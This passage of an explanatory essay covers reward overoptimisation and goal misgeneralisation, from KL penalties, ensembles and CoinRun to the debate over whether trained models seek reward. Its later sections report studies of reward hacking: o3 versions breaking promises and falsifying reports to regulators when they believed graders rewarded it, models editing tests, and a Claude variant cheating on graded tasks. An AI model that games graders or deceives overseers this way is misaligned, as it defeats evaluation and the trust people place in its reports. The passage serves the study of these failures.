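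The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge may also favour the immediate-answer side, since it answers immediately too and belongs to the same model family. When a different judge compared the best stories from two settings, it preferred the immediate-answer side in 42 of 80 cases, which could easily be chance. In one of these settings, 94% of the highly rated stories began with the same line. This repetition would probably lower readers' opinions of the stories more than it lowered the gold judge's ratings.

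### KL penalties and early stopping

The most common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original policy. In Gao and colleagues' runs, this had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty, and a stronger penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

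Raychev and colleagues found that weaker restraint worked better over the range they tried. The highest gold rating rose from under 400 with the strongest of five settings to over 1,100 with the weakest. Those runs were short, so the strongly restrained policies may not have had time to reach higher ratings. The result fits the view that a penalty helps only after the gold rating has peaked and slows progress before then.

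Whether a penalty can work depends on how large the rarest errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed, meaning huge errors are extremely rare, loosening the penalty can raise true quality as high as one likes. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous score and be no better than the original policy.

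For example, suppose the original policy writes a strange reply once in a billion answers, and the reward model overrates it by a million points. A new policy that writes it once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, gains 1,000 points on average. Its KL divergence from the original is only 0.013 nats, less than a hundredth of the figure for best of 10, so no sensible KL penalty would prevent this. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but future rewards may not.

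*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stricter stopping rule. If developers can put an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can stop training as soon as some reward within that angle might start to fall. This provably prevents the true reward from falling, but the authors concede that it can give up a lot of reward. A commenter worried that training would have to stop before an agent rewarded for moving right in a Mario game learned to jump the first pit.

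### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three models score a familiar answer at 2, 2 and 2, and a strange one at 6, 1 and 0. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.33. But subtracting the standard deviation of each answer's scores lowers the strange answer to −0.29 and leaves the familiar one at 2, so the familiar answer wins. It also wins if each answer is given its lowest score.

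Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the members of such an ensemble differ. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs with different random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. But on two of the tasks, summarisation and dialogue, a pair of models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, and RL increased the disagreement.

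Ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and they worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. They did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. For example, policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and policies trained for summary quality made them too long. Two similar value networks in offline Q-learning can also share mistakes. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), ensembles cannot fully solve the problem without additional information about unfamiliar responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments that cautious scoring helps particularly when labels are noisy.

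### Fresh labels

New comparisons supply that information directly. After some training, people can compare answers from the current policy, and developers can fit the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to estimate the benefit. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k and starts with a new reward model, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

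The benefit of k rounds over a single round is therefore βd log k. A second round adds 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd. This assumes that distances add up and that α and β stay the same from round to round.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and reward models of 70 million. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled new pairs. With the first reward model, the gold score collapsed below its starting point once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score at that divergence stayed positive by the fourth round. Most methods gained little after the third round, as the formula suggests, and some overoptimisation remained.

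Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original weights was safer than continuing from the previous round, because a policy that had overoptimised badly often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

Collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs is arguably the remedy for extrapolation that best addresses the cause, because it adds training data for the kinds of outputs the policy now produces. It is also the most expensive remedy, and all the evidence from gold models rests on the assumption that the new labels are correct.

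### Automatically checked rewards

Developers can do without the reward model when a program can verify the answer. A program that compares a final number with the correct one gives the same result however unusual the working is, so it does not need to extrapolate. This removes the error in the length example, as long as correctness is all that people want.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a hand-written rule can't easily capture some qualities, and that a badly specified rule leads systems to follow it at the expense of its purpose. For example, a model trained with GRPO earned a reward for short answers by writing meaningless symbols. The program measured the length of every answer correctly, but length was the wrong measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a similar result from 2026 for prompts. A changed prompt raised a score for the quality of a system's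 explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

### When feedback expresses value

Human labels can also be wrong about what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this kind of error, because its gold labels are correct by definition. They mention a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. More labels from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same behaviour.

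Even when people judge honestly and see everything, a learner can make a subtler mistake by treating feedback that expresses value as if it expressed reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025; accepted for AAAI 2026) shows what happens when it does. People often prefer a situation because of what it will lead to. For example, someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still choose them for health reasons.

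The example has three states, which one can think of as waiting, preparation and a goal. A waiting agent gets a chance to prepare in 1 step out of 100. Preparation gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can move to the goal, which gives 20 and returns it to waiting, or it can prepare again. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

| State | True reward | Value, relative to waiting |
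|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 |

The values count all future reward above the average of 0.19 per step. Preparation has a high value because the agent loses 1 unit of reward now and gains 20 on the next step. A person who understands the task will therefore strongly prefer a clip where the agent starts preparing over one where it keeps waiting.

The standard method models that choice using only the rewards of the states in the clips, so it must give preparation a high reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps covering all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. Under this fitted reward, preparing for ever earns 18.6 per step and completing cycles earns 0.38, so an agent trained on it prepares for ever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible.

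The agent still never moves on from preparation when the confusion is much smaller. If the fitted reward is 93% true reward and 7% value, preparation scores 0.37, while the full cycle averages 0.20 per step. The paper proves that any fixed degree of confusion has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the opportunities are rare enough.

The agent prepares forever even though the comparisons cover every state, people answer them sensibly, and the reward model predicts their answers perfectly, so the failure isn't caused by extrapolation. Replacing Q-learning with REINFORCE would change nothing, because preparing forever maximises the fitted reward. This failure requires a rewarding state that the agent can't return to often and a useful but unrewarding state that it can.

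Both conditions held when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Hand-written rewards can have the same flaw. In a well-known boat race, designers gave points for targets along the course, and the agent circled through the same few targets without finishing a lap. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that earns reward each time a patient briefly resists a compulsion, so it would stop earning reward if it cured the patient.

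The formal result covers only the three-state example, and the authors expect real cases to satisfy their definition only loosely. A person comparing two complete, self-contained answers has little to predict about what happens next, so the danger is probably greater for agents that people judge partway through long tasks.

One remedy is to model the anticipation. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a method that scores a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, r(s₀) + … + r(s_T−1) + V(s_T), and learns both r and V from people's choices. The preference for preparation can then go into V instead of r. Another remedy is to reward changes in value, as in the evolved-reward experiments, so that an agent gains nothing by standing still. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate means from ends perfectly, and in their example the failure occurs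 even when the reward still includes only a little of the value of means.

### Extending concepts deliberately

Every reward model extends people's judgements to new situations, usually in whatever way is easiest for the network to learn. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes extending them deliberately. He calls this *concept extrapolation* and explains it in a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.

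Armstrong's main example is a set of pictures of faces. The smiling ones have "happy" written on them and the others have "sad", and an AI receives a reward for the happy pictures. The expression and the word always agree, so the AI can't tell from the rewards which one it is being rewarded for. If it later learns to change the text, it can write "happy" on a picture of a miserable face. Armstrong wants the system to notice when two features it had treated as one no longer match, and to produce several candidate rewards, one for expressions and one for words, instead of silently continuing with either.

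Labels alone don't determine how many candidates there should be. Armstrong describes pictures with one digit above another, where both are 0 or both are 1. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but every curve of each digit would also predict the label. Unlabelled pictures can narrow this down. If many show a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, the system should consider other features.

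The members of an ordinary ensemble disagree only where chance has made them differ, and Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all favoured long summaries. A system that looked for incompatible explanations of the same labels could in principle have produced one model that rewarded length and another that rewarded content, but someone would still have to choose between them. Van Roy suggests learning about rewards continually and, when the stakes are high, asking people what they want.

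Armstrong says he strongly believes, but has not proved, that a good model of the world would make sensible candidates fairly easy to find. An AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that it should fill the universe with such videos, since that fits its data perfectly. But the hypothesis that the videos are evidence about real people who can be happy or sad is also quite simple, and much closer to the data than, say, a hypothesis about the movements of Jupiter's moons.

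Armstrong's formalism compares the predictions of an old and a new description of the world. Under it, extrapolation can succeed, but it can also fail because there are too many options. Some concepts also have more than one legitimate successor. Temperature, for example, became both a quantity in physics and a fact about how heat feels. Armstrong therefore regards whether human values can be extrapolated as a question more for experiments than for theory. The benchmark he described tests image classification, and he hoped to extend the work to reinforcement learning.

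## CoinRun and o3: what a trained policy pursues in new situations

In Armstrong's pictures of faces, the expression and the word always agreed, so it was impossible to tell from the labels which one earned the reward. The same ambiguity can arise with policies even when the reward function is right everywhere, because several policies may earn full reward in training and then behave differently in situations not included in training.

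### A coin in an unexpected place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

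The researchers used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The CoinRun agent's failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skill and used it to go to the wrong place. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also get no reward, but it would have lost its skill and could do little except have accidents.

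Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell the two failures apart. They compare the probability of an agent's path if it pursues some goal with the probability of that path if it follows an arbitrary rule for choosing actions. When reward is low and the first probability is higher, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. They could calculate both probabilities on a small grid, where one policy walked to the goal's old position. Its path was about eight million times more probable if it was pursuing a goal than if it was following an arbitrary rule. Another policy, which got stuck when its starting point moved, had only a 7% chance of being goal-directed. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

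An agent can collect many coins without pursuing them, so the share it collects can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar experiment, with 100,000 training levels, in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the way through a level often leads past the coin. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. The agent didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving right after missing it.

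### How much variety the training needs

Langosco and colleagues' agents became much better at pursuing the coin when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more such levels helped further. The incentive at 2% was small, since an agent that missed 41% of moved coins, as in the 2023 experiment, would lose about 0.8% of its reward on that mixture of levels (0.02 × 0.41).

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in it.

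Variety helped more slowly in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. They were somewhat surprised that the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. This was probably because heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, so it lost little reward.

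The length of training matters too. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top left region and passed through the cheese if it could. In a third stage it went straight to the cheese. The policy became more complex and lost less reward with each stage. Developers who stopped training at the second stage would have had an agent that pursued the corner, even though the training data included episodes in which that was the wrong goal.

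Features other than position can also mislead an agent. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent usually chose by colour.

In another maze, the reward came from opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. The policy turned a means into an end, as the reward model did in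 the previous section, even though the reward here was correct.

### The critic and the policy learned different goals

PPO trains a critic as well as a policy, so Langosco and colleagues could check whether the two extrapolated the same way. They showed the CoinRun critic 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they traced which parts of an image raised the estimate, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

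The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so a policy that followed those values would have stopped there or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the policy reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to move right.

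The two proxies were indistinguishable in training because no agent could pass through the wall. The critic had to predict how soon the reward would come, and an approaching wall predicted this as well as an approaching coin did. The policy only had to choose an action, and moving right was nearly always correct. Each component probably learned whatever was simplest for its own task.

This is direct evidence that a value function and a policy can make different errors outside the training data, even when one has trained the other. Correcting the critic might therefore not be enough to correct the policy. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could still pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values, because the critic guides the policy only in states that come up in training.

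### Turner's case against reward as a goal

The CoinRun agent pursued neither the coin nor reward as such. Researchers disagree about whether more capable systems, which may know they are in training, will come to pursue reward itself. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that they generally won't. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward over doing the task when it can't have both.

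His argument is about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. In REINFORCE, the return is only a multiplier that sets how much more likely an action becomes in similar situations. The policy doesn't need to represent the return.

Turner's example is a system that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to deliver reward. Each press strengthens whatever made the system recognise rubbish and move it. Later the system may learn that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, because training has never strengthened a decision made in order to get the button pressed. A system that cared about tidying might even avoid pressing the button because it foresees that doing so would change what it cares about.

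Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things all score the same. Evolution, the example in Soares's argument, selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

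He also doesn't think convergence theorems help, because they assume a learner that tries every action repeatedly. If an addictive drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, such a learner would eventually travel there to take it. Real agents can decline to try things, so the theorems don't apply to them.

To illustrate the ambiguity with the two-step task, suppose that state M contains a note naming the action that the grader, the process that assigns reward, will reward. In training the note always names A, which is also the action the developers want. A policy that picks A and a policy that follows the note both earn 3, and REINFORCE strengthens whichever one the network is using. The two policies choose different actions only if the note later names B.

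Turner does expect capable agents to care weakly about reward, as many people do. He also concedes that varied training might strengthen thoughts about reward, because solving mazes and writing sonnets would both reinforce them, while each skill would be reinforced only by its own task. He had not yet analysed language models, which have already learned a lot before reinforcement learning begins.

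### Replies about better scores and inner planners

A critic commenting on *Reward is not the optimization target* agreed that trained policies probably don't optimise anything in a pure sense, but thought training would usually favour policies that aim at reward. The critic argued that a system that understands its situation can choose whatever it expects to be rewarded, which earns more reward than trying to do the task whenever the two differ, and that they will differ because no grader is perfect.

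Suppose that in the example, an error in the grader makes the note name B in 5 of every 100 episodes, and that in those episodes B earns a reward of 3 and A earns nothing. A policy that always picks A averages 2.85, and one that follows the note averages 3. The difference is 5% of the reward, several times the 0.8% it would have been in CoinRun with moved coins. On this view, flawed reward models not only reward some bad answers but also push training towards policies that track the grader.

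Turner answered that a policy's better score doesn't explain how gradient updates would produce it. He imagined an agent that has learned to like raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each, and faces a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. If the agent foresees that the blueberry would change its tastes, it may stay out of the maze. An episode that the agent always avoids contributes nothing to the policy gradient, however large its return would be.

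Another critic found this agent implausible, arguing that if it can predict that the blueberry would change its tastes, it can also predict the reward, and a planning system would use that prediction to get the blueberry. The critic thought Turner was picturing a model-free learner that had somehow acquired the ability to plan without using it to earn more reward.

"Model-free" describes how a policy is trained, and the trained policy can still plan. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained networks with memory in ForageWorld, a simulated environment where agents must explore, remember food patches and survive. The algorithm used no model of the environment, but the networks developed organised exploration, memory for several features of each patch, and implicit planning. The researchers could detect this only with methods borrowed from neuroscience.

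But a planner needs some standard for judging plans, and Byrnes argues that this standard may be learned values that differ from the reward in new situations. The foraging networks could have been planning for food, for reward or for neither in particular. Another participant in the debate expected agents to maximise some plausible extension of their training reward. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both such extensions, so the prediction is useful only with a theory of which one a network will pursue.

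### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The CoinRun agents can't settle the dispute because, unlike language models, they could not have represented their own training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

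They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition is broader than Turner's because it includes both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that pleases the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself.

When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs under which the two would behave differently. They trained each copy on about 20 million tokens of invented articles, memos and transcripts, thousands of documents written as though the false claims were true. Stating the claims in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a model may disbelieve an odd claim or recognise a test. In one test that used a prompt, GPT-5.5 inferred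 the purpose and wrote its code in the users' preferred style.

The first beliefs concerned harmless choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards single quotes and users prefer double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader wants them) − (rate of single quotes when users want them)

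If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. To average across features, the researchers used log-odds, because the rate of a habit that a model already shows 95% of the time can rise by only 5 points.

The two preferences had to conflict, because in early trials with only one, models often inferred that whatever one party wanted, the others wanted too. A model that started using single quotes after learning about the grader's preference might then have been trying to please users.

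The team first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to favour graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems it identified the right party each time. On three other tests it worked for the grader and leadership models, but the user model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that the user model had learned its preference badly, since the original model already favoured graders.

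### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in one long reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding habits, two directions of belief, and six possible pairs drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

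The later versions favoured the grader more strongly over each of the other three parties. When neither party was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. If the later versions had simply learned the documents better, all the gaps should have grown, so that explanation is less likely. The increase was clear on the short Python problems, but small or uncertain on a set of realistic programming exercises.

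The second experiment tested honesty. To get a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
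|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Before reading any invented documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. So learning that the grader rewards finishing had little effect on its behaviour, but learning that it rewards honesty changed its behaviour almost completely. We would expect this if the late version already assumed that graders reward finished work. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, and broke its promise.

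Models also responded to information about graders when they had not been given invented beliefs. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Training on exploitable tasks had a similar effect on other models. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for code that passed automatic tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something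 broader than that specific behaviour.

These results count against the expectation that reward will have only a minor influence on trained models' behaviour. They also support the first critic's argument, since models sided more with the grader after training in which they could earn the reward without doing the task. But they don't show that o3 values reward for its own sake, the claim Turner mainly disputes, because the measure would also detect other motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

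### How far the o3 result extends

The evidence for an increase comes from one run of one model. Most of the tasks were short, and the researchers can't rule out that the documents changed the models in unintended ways. Not all measures show a trend. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders at similar rates, in 30% and 32% of transcripts.

In an independent attempt to repeat the result, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards were compared, and the effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to make their method reliable, and they warn that failure to find the effect in a new model may be due to a poor set-up. The effect may also really be absent in Olmo. It is uncertain how common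 the effect is, because it appeared in one run and not in the other.

Reward-seeking can also be confined to situations that resemble training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the most exploitable tasks they could find. It cheated freely on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. The policy seems to have learned to treat graded tasks as a separate kind of situation, so its behaviour in a new setting depends on whether it classifies that setting as graded.

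Some released models now rarely cheat in some tests. In December 2026, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported results from the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Low rates are good news about how a model behaves, but they are weak evidence about its motive, because a reward-seeking model that recognised the test would also avoid cheating.

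### How a trait spreads during training

The o3 measurements show that a trait became more common, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, offers a general framework, the *Trait Selection Decomposition*, that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, checked it on several training set-ups and models. They want to replace qualitative arguments, like the one between Turner and his critics, with measurements.

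A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from population genetics. Let s be 1 for answers that have some trait and 0 for the rest, and let w be an answer's new probability divided by its old one. For a fixed set of questions, one update changes the trait's frequency by

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s)

This is the first term of the Price equation, with a mean fitness of 1. The second term is zero because an answer's traits don't change when it becomes more probable.

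Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers sound confident, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. Confident answers then make up 50% of the total. An update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and of every wrong one by 0.9. The share of confident answers rises to 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.51, although the grader never rewarded confidence. The increase of 0.01 is the covariance between an answer's multiplier and whether it sounds confident.

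The paper first tests this idea on a table of 512 questions with 16 possible answers each, trained with GRPO. The reward depends on an answer's quality and not on the trait, though the trait correlates with quality. As the equation predicts, traits become more common if they correlate positively with reward and rarer if they correlate negatively. This agrees with Turner's point that training selects for whatever accompanies reward. It also means reward-seeking will spread if answers produced by thinking about the grader score above average.

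### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could become dominant even from a very low starting probability if training was diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it did and did not become dominant was nearly a straight line when starting probability and training diversity were plotted on logarithmic scales.

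A simple calculation, not taken from either source, produces such a line. It assumes K kinds of task, equally common in training. Each kind has its own shortcut, which works only on that kind, and one general method works on all of them. A method that works earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. The general method has one softmax preference, g, shared by all the tasks, and each shortcut has its own preference, h.

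The policy gradient raises a successful strategy's preference in proportion to how often the policy uses it. Every task contributes to g, but only one kind in K contributes to any particular h, so the two preferences grow in the ratio

dg / dh = K eᵍ / eʰ

With g₀ and h₀ for the starting values, integration gives

e^(−g₀) − e^(−g) = K ( e^(−h₀) − e^(−h) )

As training continues, at least one preference grows without limit. The left side can't exceed e^(−g₀), and the right side can't exceed K e^(−h₀). If the first of these limits is smaller, g grows without limit while h stays finite, and the general method takes over. This happens when

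K > e^(h₀ − g₀)

The right-hand side is the shortcut's initial probability divided by the general method's. If a model starts by using the shortcut 10% of the time and the general method 0.1% of the time, the general method wins once there are more than 100 kinds of task. If the general method is ten times rarer at the start, the threshold rises to 1,000. Plotting the threshold against the general method's initial probability gives a straight line on logarithmic scales.

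The calculation assumes that the general method transfers perfectly between tasks and the shortcuts not at all, whereas real networks are somewhere in between. The argument also has a gap, because trying to do what the user wants is a general method too. If both general methods always earn full reward, variety strengthens them equally, and the model still favours the one it used more often at the start. Variety alone therefore doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Errors in the grader do favour reward-seeking, because they let a model that tracks the grader score higher. A model's habits from its earlier training on text could also favour it.

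This also limits the CoinRun remedy. Moving the coin during training corrected the agents because running to the end of the level then lost reward. A skilled reward-seeker earns whatever the grader gives, so no new training level makes it lose reward. As Højmark and colleagues point out, adding situations where a proxy and the intended goal differ may therefore fail when the proxy is the grader's judgement. Better graders would remove the advantage of reward-seeking over honest work, but they would not penalise reward-seeking.

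An experiment could separate the effects of task variety and grader quality by training the same model on ten kinds of task and on a thousand, with equal computing power. Each version would be trained once with accurate graders and once with graders that make known mistakes. If variety matters by itself, the gap in the grader's favour should grow with variety even when the graders are accurate. If it grows only when the graders make mistakes, their quality matters more.
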